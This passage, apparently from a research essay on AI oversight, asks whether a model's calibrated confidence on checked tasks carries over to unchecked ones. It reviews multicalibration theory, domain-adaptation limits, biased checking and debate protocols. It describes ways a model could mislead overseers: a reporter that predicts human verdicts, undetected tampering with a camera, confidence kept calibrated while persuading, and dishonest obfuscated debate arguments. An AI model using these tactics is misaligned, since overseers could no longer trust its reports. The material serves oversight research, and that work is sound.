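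Calibration at each confidence level within each length would have prevented this. To control the error at level v in the target, the proof has to replace the weight w(x) in the identity with w(x) multiplied by an indicator of f(x) = v, so C has to contain something close to that product. Similarly, Ye and Li prove that if the confidence is multicalibrated in the source over all products of a weighting function and a group, it is multicalibrated over those groups in the target. The tolerance grows by an amount proportional to the distance between the true weight and the nearest weighting function.

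The labels still come only from the source, but fewer of them apply to each product because the products describe smaller sets of tasks. In the table, long tasks make up 20% of the checked tasks, but long tasks marked with 80% confidence make up only 10%.

*HappyMap* (2023) extends the theorem to prediction intervals, which suit numerical outcomes such as the time a program takes to run. If the intervals are meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, the actual rate on an unseen target differs from 90% by at most α + β, where β measures how far the true weight is from C. Earlier methods for intervals under covariate shift needed the exact weight, but this one only needs C to contain a weight close to it.

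### Deaths and votes

Kim and colleagues tested the theorem on two American health surveys linked to death certificates, which let them check their estimates of how many participants died within 15 years. The source survey covered 20,050 adults and the target survey 19,738. The source had twice the target's share of people aged 75 and over, and mortality was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target. The researchers trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on details such as age, income, smoking and health. They then corrected it on source data, using ridge regression (a form of linear regression) to search for weighted groups with a gap between predicted and actual mortality.

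The table gives the size of the error in percentage points for the whole target and some of its groups.

| Group | True mortality | Source average | Propensity weighting | Random forest | Forest after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57% | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Men | 18.77% | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Women | 16.48% | 8.63 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.23% | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
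| Aged 75 and over | 86.25% | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

Most of the improvement came from using a predictor with good information about each person, which reduced the error from 10.10 points to 1.11. The correction roughly halved the remaining error. It also lowered the forest's error in all but the oldest of the 12 groups that Kim and colleagues report. A hybrid method that trained a forest on reweighted source data did slightly better overall, with an error of 0.35 points, but it required the target's inputs during training and was off by 5.18 points for the youngest group.

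For the youngest group, the estimate was 1.76 percentage points too high. True mortality was only 2.23%, so this was a relative error of 79%, and the source average for people of that age would have been slightly more accurate. An overseer who relies on a model's estimate of a 1% chance of a serious error would have the same problem, because the theorem limits the absolute error and allows a small probability to be wrong by a large factor.

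The difference between the two surveys was also fairly mild. For a harsher test, Kim and colleagues used 31,319 online interviews with volunteers to estimate 2014 midterm turnout in artificial target populations. They estimated how the volunteers differed from a high-quality reference sample, then exaggerated the difference by raising the odds behind the weights to a power q. With q = 3, for example, odds of 4 become 64. They did this with three models of the original difference: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with interactions between pairs of features, and a decision tree.

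The error of the uncorrected forest grew steadily with q. Correction with ridge regression kept the error about as low as propensity weighting did, though the propensity-weighted estimates varied a lot from sample to sample. Correction with decision trees worked when a tree had generated the shift but left considerable error when a logistic model had. A tree gives everyone in the same branch the same weight, while logistic weights differ sharply from person to person, so the class of trees probably contained nothing close to them. The source data and the outcomes were the same in each case, and whether the guarantee was useful depended on the choice of C.

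### Choosing the weighting functions

Ye and Li reached almost the opposite ranking in their own simulations. They tested on irregular, nonlinear groups and weightings of simulated data that had not been specified to the algorithm. Correcting with constants or linear functions helped little, while correcting with trees reduced both the average bias and the squared error much more. They recommend matching the class to the expected shift when the overseer knows something about it, and otherwise using trees as a safer default. The voting experiment suggests that trees are not very safe when the shift is smooth and extreme. An overseer can at least collect the unchecked inputs, estimate their weights with a classifier, and see whether any function in C comes close to them.

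The guarantee can cover more weighting functions than the algorithm searches. The correction algorithm is a form of boosting, which builds a complicated predictor by adding many simple ones. Ye and Li show that if it ran to its limit, the predictor would have no remaining error against any sum of the functions it had searched. This adds little when those functions are a fixed list of groups, but a great deal when they are small decision trees, because sums of trees can approximate very irregular weights. In practice the algorithm stops early, and the error it leaves grows in proportion to the size of the weighting function, so the guarantee is still weaker for extreme shifts.

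None of this helps if the records omit the feature that matters. When Ye and Li withheld the group variables from both the initial predictor and the correction step, calibration hardly improved with any class, including trees.

Their bound on the number of checked tasks is of the order of (V + log(B/δ))/α², where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the class is, B is the number of corrections, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With V = 20, B = 10, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this is about 10,000 checked tasks, ignoring constants. Earlier analyses that drew a fresh sample for each correction needed B times as many. The tasks can come from several sources, such as programs, exam questions and short proofs. The misfit in the bound is then an average over the sources, each with its own weight relative to the target.

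Good labels are often scarce, and Kern and colleagues studied a way to use fewer of them. They wanted to predict how much a treatment helps patients with given characteristics, and they had a large observational study and a small randomised trial. Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can distort the results of an observational study, and randomisation avoids that problem. They trained a predictor on the large study, then used the trial to find and correct its errors. In simulations this reduced bias under increasingly large covariate shifts, although specialised methods used the data more efficiently when there was no shift. An overseer could do the same with a large set of answers graded by another model and a small set graded by experts. The guarantee would then depend on the expert set, which has to overlap with the target.

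### From calibrated to accurate

A model can be calibrated on the target and still predict poorly on individual tasks, so overseers may want accuracy to carry over too. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that it can under covariate shift. Their theorem guarantees that squared error on every covered target is within 3γ of the lowest any predictor could achieve, where γ is a margin the overseer chooses.

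The class has to meet two conditions. Multiplying any function in it by any of the possible weights must give another function in the class. On any large enough set of tasks where the best possible predictor beats a constant prediction by γ, some function in the class must also beat that constant prediction by γ.

The second condition is demanding. If every mathematical argument is either valid or invalid, the best possible predictor assigns each one 1 or 0, and the class must contain functions that partly distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. An overseer who had such functions could already check the arguments in part. *HappyMap* makes a similar assumption for its own bound on the squared error of individual predictions, namely that its class includes an approximation of p\* itself.

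Wu and colleagues' theorem also requires more precision than any realistic number of checked tasks could establish. For a model with m confidence levels, the multicalibration error, measured as a mean square, must be at most γ⁶/(256m²). With ten levels and γ = 0.01, which allows an excess squared error of 0.03, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why a rich enough class leads to accuracy than as a procedure for overseers to follow.

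### Groups that depend on the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the chance of being right on a given input stays the same. Wu and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing groups defined by both the input and the outcome, such as "long arguments that turned out to be wrong". Suppose that 50 of 100 long arguments are right. Giving the right ones a weight of 0.5 and the wrong ones a weight of 1.5 lowers the accuracy on long arguments to 25%. Weights that depend only on the input cannot do this, because they treat all arguments with the same features alike.

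No single confidence for long arguments can match accuracies of both 50% and 25%, so the model has to rely on features that indicate the same chance of being right in every environment. For example, suppose an overseer has checked answers to textbook exercises and to competition problems. Neatly laid-out answers are right 90% of the time in the first set but only 60% in the second, while answers that the model reaches twice in independent attempts are right 80% of the time in both. If the mix of the two sets changes, a predictor based on agreement between attempts stays calibrated, but one based on neatness does not. Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration over these joint groups is equivalent, up to tolerances, to invariance. A predictor is invariant if the same rule for turning some summary of the input into a probability is the best such rule in every environment. To achieve this,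 it may have to ignore features that are useful in one environment and misleading in another.

Their guarantee limits miscalibration when the class contains the joint weight for every target of interest and the mean-square multicalibration error is at most α. Under these conditions, readjusting the confidence scale can lower the squared error on any of those targets by at most 2√α. The best readjustment removes the whole miscalibration term in the identity from the first section, so that term is also at most 2√α. If α is 0.0001, the limit is 0.02, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 14 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

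A class of joint groups can easily be too rich for any predictor to satisfy. With groups based on inputs alone, the perfect predictor p\* always satisfies the condition. But if the class includes the function h(x, y) = y, the condition requires the confidence to always equal the outcome, which is impossible whenever the inputs leave any uncertainty. Wu and colleagues show that the largest class a given calibrated predictor can satisfy consists of the joint weights of all the targets on which it stays calibrated, and their linear combinations.

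Missing labels are a more serious obstacle for an overseer. Under covariate shift, anyone with unchecked tasks can estimate the weights from the inputs. A joint weight also depends on the outcomes in the target, which the overseer lacks. Wu and colleagues offer two substitutes. The first requires labelled data from several environments and trains a classifier to predict which environment an input and its outcome came from. The predictions supply the joint weights, and their combinations make up the class. The second needs labels from only one source and gives more weight to the examples that an initial model got most wrong, on the assumption that they come from an under-represented population. With either method, the overseer assumes that the checked tasks already vary in the way that separates them from the unchecked ones. If an open problem differs from a competition problem in some new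 way, the theorem doesn't apply.

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on three prediction tasks with real shifts. They measured prediction error or correlation, so the results bear on calibration only indirectly. In predicting personal income, with occupations as the environments, their algorithm had an error of 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.455 for the best of nine other methods. In predicting a merchant ship's power consumption, they had labels from a single source and used the second substitute, and the error fell from 1.92 to 1.61, with standard errors of about 0.2. In estimating poverty from satellite images of new countries, the correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas rose from 0.48 to 0.50, well within the noise. Models trained on labels from the target did far better on all three tasks, with errors of 0.332 and 1.18 and a correlation of 0.71.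 On income and ship power, the algorithm closed about 40% of the gap between ordinary training and training on target labels.

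## When the guarantee fails on unchecked tasks

The transfer theorem depends on overlap, the absence of concept shift, true labels and a group class that covers the shift. Any of these conditions can easily fail, and the overseer often can't tell from the checked data.

### Two worlds with the same checked data

Suppose half of the unchecked tasks are programs like those the staff have tested, and half are research arguments of a kind nobody has checked. The model gets 58% of the programs right. Its accuracy over all the unchecked tasks is then 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 if every research argument is wrong, and 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79 if every one is right.

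The checked tasks, their labels and the stated confidences are identical in both worlds, so an algorithm that relies only on them cannot distinguish the two worlds. Its average confidence in the research arguments will therefore be at least 50 points off in one of them. Multicalibration doesn't help, because it places no condition on the confidence for a group with no checked members.

Testing more programs makes the 58% figure more precise but leaves the range just as wide, because its width equals the share of tasks that are of the unseen kind. If that share were 10%, overall accuracy would lie between 52% and 62%. The same arithmetic applies at each confidence level. If 30% of the unchecked answers given 90% confidence are of an unseen kind and the rest are calibrated, accuracy at that level can be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

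Researchers in domain adaptation, which concerns training on one distribution of data and predicting on another, have studied what else one would need to assume. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class H of rules that assign 0 or 1 to each input. For an overseer, such a rule would predict whether an answer is right. Let ε_P(h) be the fraction of source tasks on which rule h errs, and ε_Q(h) the fraction of target tasks. Apart from sampling error,

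$$\varepsilon_Q(h)\le\varepsilon_P(h)+D+\lambda$$

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h errs only where h\* errs or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding these up gives the bound.

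Anyone with unlabelled tasks from both distributions can estimate D, which depends only on the rules' predictions. Estimating λ takes labels from the target.

For example, let H contain every rule that accepts answers above some confidence threshold. Suppose 60% of the checked programs are right, and a threshold of 80% accepts all of them plus some wrong ones that make up another 10% of the programs. The threshold then errs on 10% of the programs. Suppose also that the target consists entirely of research arguments, and that the model's confidence has the same distribution over them as over the programs. The rules in H depend only on confidence, so D is zero. If the threshold also errs on 10% of the arguments, λ is at most 0.2 and the bound is at most 0.3. But if every argument is wrong, the threshold errs on the 70% of them that it accepts. The best single rule is then to accept nothing,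 which errs on 60% of the programs and none of the arguments, so λ is 0.6 and the bound is 0.7.

Covariate shift holds trivially throughout this example because no input occurs in both sets, so no input can have a different chance of being right in each. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove a general limit of this assumption in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They consider two further assumptions, that the two sets of inputs look similar and that one rule does well on both. Covariate shift with only one of these is not enough for any algorithm without labels from the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the error can then exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than tossing a coin. Ben David, Lu and colleagues also construct pairs of problems that look identical in the available inputs, where reweighting the source helps greatly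 in one and does great damage in the other.

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people read these results too pessimistically. Their proof relies on cases that would be hard to learn even without a shift, so it doesn't apply to problems a learner could solve if source and target were the same. This is a fair objection to treating all domain adaptation as hopeless, but it gives the overseer no information about kinds of arguments that nobody has checked.

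A better reply is that the two worlds are not equally plausible. Programs and proofs share much structure, and a model that has learned to notice a missing case in a program may notice one in a proof. But this is an assumption about how the model learns. As the AISI agenda notes, infinitely many functions fit any training set and differ elsewhere, and the one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of its architecture and training procedure to favor some functions over others. Experiments can provide evidence about those biases, but the calibration guarantee cannot because it holds equally in both worlds.

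### Rare tasks with large weights

Overlap can also barely hold. Suppose long proofs make up 1% of the checked tasks and all of the unchecked ones. Each long proof then has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. If C contains the group of long proofs and the tolerance is α = 0.005, the average confidence on long proofs can be off by 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. In general, if the functions in C never exceed 1 and the largest weight is W, a tolerance of α on the checked tasks allows an error of up to Wα on the unchecked ones.

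Following the theorem, an overseer could add the weight itself to C, so that the condition directly limits the gap on long proofs to 0.005. The difficulty is then getting enough labels. If about half of the long proofs are correct, measuring their accuracy with a standard error of half a percentage point requires 10,000 labeled long proofs, and it takes a random sample of a million tasks to include that many.

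Weights of this size can result from modest differences. If being long, coming from an unfamiliar field and needing a new idea are each five times as common among unchecked tasks as among checked ones, and these features are independent, a task with all three has a weight of 125. Statisticians often cap such weights to keep a few cases from dominating an estimate. When Kim and colleagues did this in their voting experiment, the propensity-weighted estimates varied much less from sample to sample, but their errors grew under the most extreme shifts.

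Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related and when a simple rule makes no errors on the target. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target tasks, which are much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

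Thin overlap is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the overseer usually chooses what to check. Choosing 100 long proofs to check gives a standard error of about five points, whereas a random sample would need 10,000 tasks to include that many long proofs. But the long proofs that people manage to check may not be typical of the rest.

### False claims that are easier to settle than true ones

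A single crash refutes the claim that a program never crashes, but confirming the claim takes an argument that covers every possible input. An overseer who tries to check many such claims will therefore settle a larger share of the false ones than of the true ones. In an invented example, a model gives 70% confidence to 1,000 claims with the same recorded features, and 700 of them are true. The overseer settles 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones.

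| Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Settled | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Not settled | 560 | 60 | 90% |

The model's 70% confidence was calibrated over all the claims, but it looks 33 points too high on the claims that could be settled. If an overseer corrects it to 37%, it will be 53 points too low on the claims that nobody could settle.

The error can also go the other way. Take 1,000 mathematical proofs of which 700 are valid, and suppose that people manage to write half of the valid ones in Lean. None of the invalid ones can pass the Lean checker. All 350 proofs that pass are valid, while only 350 of the other 650 are, or 54%. (The three papers that OpenAI withdrew, none of them with Lean code, fit this pattern but are too few to establish it.)

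The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of true claims for each false one. If the overseer settles a fraction a of the true claims and a fraction b of the false ones, then

$$\text{odds if settled}=\text{odds}\times\frac{a}{b},\qquad\text{odds if not settled}=\text{odds}\times\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

In the table, the odds of 7 to 3 fall by a factor of four among the settled claims and rise by a factor of four among the others.

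Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming ignorability, meaning that among inputs with the same features, whether a case lands in the source or the target doesn't depend on its outcome. Selective checking violates this assumption. It is a form of concept shift, and grouping cases by their features can't reveal it when settled and unsettled claims look the same in the records. The joint weights of Wu and colleagues, which depend on outcomes as well as inputs, could describe the shift, but calculating them requires a and b.

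The best remedy is to choose claims at random before anyone tries to check them, then work on each one until it is settled, however long that takes. This works when checking takes a lot of work but is possible. Otherwise, the overseer can make an explicit assumption about which claims tend to get settled and work out what it implies for the rest. With 380 claims settled and 37% of those true, suppose false claims are between one and four times as likely to be settled as true ones. Then between 37% and 90% of the unsettled claims are true. Such a wide range may be of little use, but it is safer than applying the 37% to every claim.

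### Learning to predict the checker

Even when the overseer gets a verdict on every answer, the verdict can be wrong. Suppose half the answers are right, and a checker approves all the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The checker then approves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of all answers. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated to the checker's approval, but its confidence is 20 points higher than its accuracy.

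Calibrating within groups can make this worse. Suppose a model gets half of its short answers and half of its long answers right. The checker approves every correct answer and catches every error in the short ones, but it also approves 80% of the wrong long ones. Confidence that is multicalibrated to the approvals will be 50% for short answers and 90% for long ones. It is therefore higher for long answers, where the checker is less reliable, even though the model is equally accurate on both.

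An overseer who knows the checker's error rates can undo the distortion. If the checker approves a fraction t of right answers, a fraction e of wrong ones and a fraction v of all answers, the share of right answers is

$$p=\frac{v-e}{t-e}$$

With the original figures this gives (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which is the correct share. But people can measure e only on tasks where they know the truth, and it is probably higher on harder tasks. If half the answers on unchecked tasks are right and the checker approves 60% of the wrong ones, it approves 80% overall. An overseer who still uses e = 0.4 would estimate that 67% of the answers are right.

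A deeper problem arises if the model learns to predict the checker's verdicts instead of the truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Its developers could therefore try to train a second output, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

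The developers can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator converts the AI's internal picture of the situation into terms that people use. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can see what happened, so they have the same training loss. If the system tampers with the camera in a way nobody can detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

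If the reporters give probabilities, both will have the same calibration error in every group of checked tasks, so multicalibration on those tasks gives no basis for choosing between them. Mistakes in the labels make the wrong reporter fit the training data better. If people answer 200 of 10,000 training questions incorrectly, a human simulator that reproduces their mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,800.

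Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the AI already understands the situation, so they don't claim that training will always produce a human simulator. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they consider a method inadequate if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This standard is much stricter than the one an overseer would apply to most software, but it suits a situation in which nobody would notice the failure.

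Several proposed remedies try to make the human simulator harder to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes training a reporter that is not useful for working out what people will believe. Developers could test this by giving the reporter's internal activity to a second model and measuring how well that model predicts human behaviour. But when people are right, correct answers also help predict what they believe. Penalizing this usefulness would therefore penalize the direct translator too, and developers would need some way to distinguish it from the human simulator.

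### Redrafting until the confidence is high

A model's confidence can be calibrated when the overseer tests it but stop being calibrated once somebody starts optimising for high confidence. Suppose a model has 950 routine tasks and 5,000 hard ones. It gives 90% confidence to all its first drafts on routine tasks, and 94% of them are right. It gives 90% confidence to only 1% of its first drafts on hard tasks, usually because they contain a persuasive mistake, and only 14% of those are right. Across both kinds of task, 900 of the 1,000 first drafts given 90% confidence are right, so the model looks calibrated when tested.

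| Answers at 90% confidence | From routine tasks | From hard tasks | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts only | 950 | 50 | 900 | 90% |
| Up to 21 drafts per task | 950 | about 950 | about 1,026 | 54% |

The first drafts are perfectly calibrated at 90% confidence, because 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. If the laboratory then lets the model redraft each answer up to 21 times and keeps the first draft that reaches 90%, the chance of getting such a draft on a hard task rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%. Half of the answers at 90% confidence now come from hard tasks, so accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.54, even though the model's confidence in any particular draft hasn't changed.

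An overseer can choose answers for their confidence without undermining calibration. If they take the most confident answer from twenty unrelated tasks drawn at random, the choice depends only on the confidence, and 90% means the same for each task. Redrafting undermines calibration because it changes which tasks supply the answers at 90%. Training a model to produce high-confidence answers could have the same effect if persuasive mistakes are easier to produce than correct solutions.

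A search can do this without any intention to deceive, as in Christiano and colleagues' security system. The system searches for actions whose predicted results seem good to people, and some of the actions it finds may only seem good. In a human version of the problem, fund managers can use derivatives to look successful for long periods while hiding the risk of a large loss, as Foster and Vohra (2011) describe in *Calibration*, a review of the theory of testing forecasters. The usual performance measures rely on returns following a normal or similar distribution, and a manager who knows this can arrange for returns that don't.

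If the group class C separates routine tasks from hard ones, multicalibration solves the problem in the example. It lowers the confidence on hard tasks from 90% to 14%, and redrafting no longer produces answers that look better than they are. The weight of the hard group at this confidence level rises only from 1 to 0.5/0.05 = 10, which is manageable. But further optimisation would favour mistakes in groups that C doesn't contain. The AISI agenda lists as an open question whether an adversary could exploit the errors that remain under an oversight method. On checkable tasks, the overseer can label a new sample of the optimised answers and recalibrate. The overseer can't do this on unchecked tasks, so it is safer not to optimise for the confidence there.

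### Passing calibration tests without knowledge

A long record of calibrated forecasts does not necessarily show that the forecaster knows anything about the events in question. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), using the example of a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. Even with no knowledge of the weather, the forecaster can choose probabilities that become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

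The forecaster has to randomise to guarantee calibration. Otherwise, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast can prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's later review proves that randomising works by treating forecasting as a game between the two, in which the forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the forecaster knew the odds by which the opponent chose the weather, rounding the true probability to the nearest permitted value would keep the expected calibration error, measured as an average squared gap, to at most 1/k. The minimax theorem for such games implies that a forecaster who doesn't know those odds can still guarantee the same bound by randomising, whatever the sequence of weather.

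*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys practical methods of this kind, which make predictions "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes". For example, if it has rained on only 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster compensates in later forecasts. The forecaster can't make these corrections without seeing outcomes, so calibration achieved this way on checked tasks would give no reason to expect calibration on unchecked ones.

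In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) identify a forecaster's expertise with refinement, which is how well the forecasts sort wet days from dry ones and corresponds to sharpness in the first section. Someone with no expertise can take an expert's forecasts and replace each one with the average outcome so far on days when the expert gave that forecast. This corrects the calibration, but the sorting still comes from the expert.

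The uninformed forecaster's calibration is still useful to a person making decisions. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in the long run, whatever the decision-maker's (bounded) gains and losses. Someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability could not have done better by consistently choosing a different action whenever that probability came up. But this result covers only the events whose outcomes the forecaster learned.

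More demanding tests do not easily distinguish forecasters who know the true probabilities from those who only know how to pass the test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that returns a pass or a fail based on a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities is very likely to pass. Sandroni proves that an uninformed forecaster who knows the test can pass with the same high probability, such as 95%, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

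One could also require calibration on many subsets of days, such as all days that follow two dry ones. This resembles multicalibration, with sets of days in place of groups of tasks. But the 2011 review describes a proof that an uninformed forecaster can eventually pass on every subset that a computer program could pick out from past weather. Foster and Vohra explain that calibration guarantees that forecasts will agree with past outcomes when someone examines the record later, whereas knowledge of the weather would make them agree with future outcomes too. In 2008, Shmaya extended the negative result to essentially every test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed.

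Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) avoids this problem by requiring more information from the forecaster, who has to commit in advance to a complete theory. The theory gives a probability after every possible history, including histories that never happen. For any random method an uninformed forecaster uses to produce a theory, there are sequences of outcomes on which the test is certain to reject that theory. An overseer with a copy of a model could ask it for such hypothetical forecasts more easily than an employer could ask a human expert. However, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. Foster and Vohra add that a similar test can take an extremely long time to reject an uninformed forecaster.

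Other ways around the problem also depend on extra assumptions. One test in the 2011 review uses sequences that encode a number followed by its factors, so an uninformed forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. Foster and Vohra thought an efficient way to do this was unlikely to exist. Another approach compares two forecasters and can identify the informed one if there is exactly one. If neither is informed, both can pass with false forecasts.

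An overseer can guard more simply against forecasts that rely on correcting past mistakes by collecting the model's confidence on a whole batch of tasks before revealing any outcomes. The model then can't use early results to adjust later forecasts, and if it knows nothing about whether its answers are right, it can't be calibrated both when they are all right and when they are all wrong. A model that knew its overall accuracy could still pass by reporting that figure as its confidence in every answer, so the overseer would also need to test refinement.

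None of these measures forces a model to reveal all the information it has. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a sender who wants to influence a receiver's decisions while staying calibrated. Suppose a model can tell which 60 of its 100 answers are right, and the overseer accepts any answer with at least 80% confidence. The model could assign 80% confidence to the 60 right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, and 0% to the other 25. Since 60/75 is 80%, its confidence is calibrated, yet the overseer accepts 15 answers that the model could have identified as wrong. Calibration does limit the damage, at least on tasks that people can check, because assigning 80% to more wrong answers would show up as overconfidence.

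## Debate in which one AI assigns probabilities to unchecked claims

The methods described so far need true outcomes for at least some tasks like the ones the overseer cares about. Debate is meant to require less. Two AI systems argue over an answer and keep narrowing the dispute until a person can settle what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI objects that a certain function returns a wrong value, and the AI that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. In the end they disagree only about which version of a library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

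In one debate protocol, one of the AIs assigns probabilities to claims that nobody will ever check. The proof that the protocol works relies on outcome indistinguishability, the condition that no test in a given class can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose two AIs debate whether a very large number x is prime, and x is the product of two different large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them may take far more computation than either debater has. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into 100 intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters know this, but the honest one can only guess which interval to dispute. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves to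 an interval that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. They doubt that the prime-number example would fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain why a factor is so much harder to find than a mistake in a short proof. But they were worried because a similar trick seemed to work on every physics question they were studying with human debaters. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

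A judge can't easily tell a long argument with a hidden flaw from a long and correct one. In both cases, one debater says the argument probably has no flaw, the other says it probably has one, and nearly every step the judge inspects is fine. An earlier protocol avoids this problem by making a debater write out the whole argument in detail that people can check, but that gives up the main advantage of debate, that people only have to look at a small part of the argument.

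### The protocol, round by round

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong and in which direction. The debate has d levels of splitting, with q subclaims at each. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the size of the rewards depends on ρ, a measure of how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors.

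1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and a coin weighted by that probability comes up yes or no. If the coin agrees with the prover, the prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims, using an agreed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if all of them are".
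3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, given how the earlier ones came out. A trusted source of randomness draws the outcomes from these probabilities, and the rule combines them into a simulated result for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. If the prover said "too low", it earns the simulated result minus the estimator's probability for the claim. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" earns nothing. At the top level these payments are divided by ρ^d.
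5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with payments ρ times as large at each level down.
6. At the bottom, a person judges a single small step, and the prover earns or loses the full difference between that judgement and the estimator's probability. The prover has to supply the evidence for this step without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the dispute.

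Nobody compares the estimator's probabilities with the truth until the last step. Before then, the rewards only test whether its probabilities for the parts of a claim agree with its probability for the whole claim.

In the prime-number debate with 100 intervals, the estimator can give "x is prime" a probability of 0% and each claim that an interval contains no factor a probability of 99%. Suppose the prover picks an interval at random and says that 99% is too low. Ignoring the scale of the payments, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the claim is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. If the prover splits the interval into 100 smaller ones, the estimator gives each of those a one in 10,000 chance of containing the factor. With q intervals at each step, the chances are 1/q and then 1/q², and the prover earns nothing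 on average unless it can locate the factor better than by guessing.

The estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If it treated the 100 intervals as independent, all of them would be empty in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of simulations. This would contradict its 0% for "x is prime", and the prover could earn money by calling that 0% too low. So the estimator has to adjust its probabilities based on earlier outcomes. Once 99 intervals have turned out to be empty, it must be certain that the last one contains the factor.

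### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most e in the probability of every subclaim can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρe. Suppose the agreed rule is that a claim is true if a majority of 12 studies support it, and eight of them do. The claim loses its majority only if at least two of the eight are wrong. To cast as much doubt as possible on the claim, a dishonest estimator could divide the eight into four pairs and give each pair a 10% chance of being wrong together, with at most one pair wrong at a time. Each study then has a 90% chance of being right, an error of ten points, but the main claim has only a 60% chance of being true, an error of 40 points. So ρ is 4.

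In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) get the same value of ρ whenever two thirds of a large set of papers support a claim. If only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error reverses the majority and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100.

The payments increase by a factor of ρ from one level to the next to offset this growth in error. Here is what an honest prover earns on average in the 12-study example with one level of splitting.

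| Estimator's probabilities | Opening payment | Consistency payment | After human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each supporting study | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
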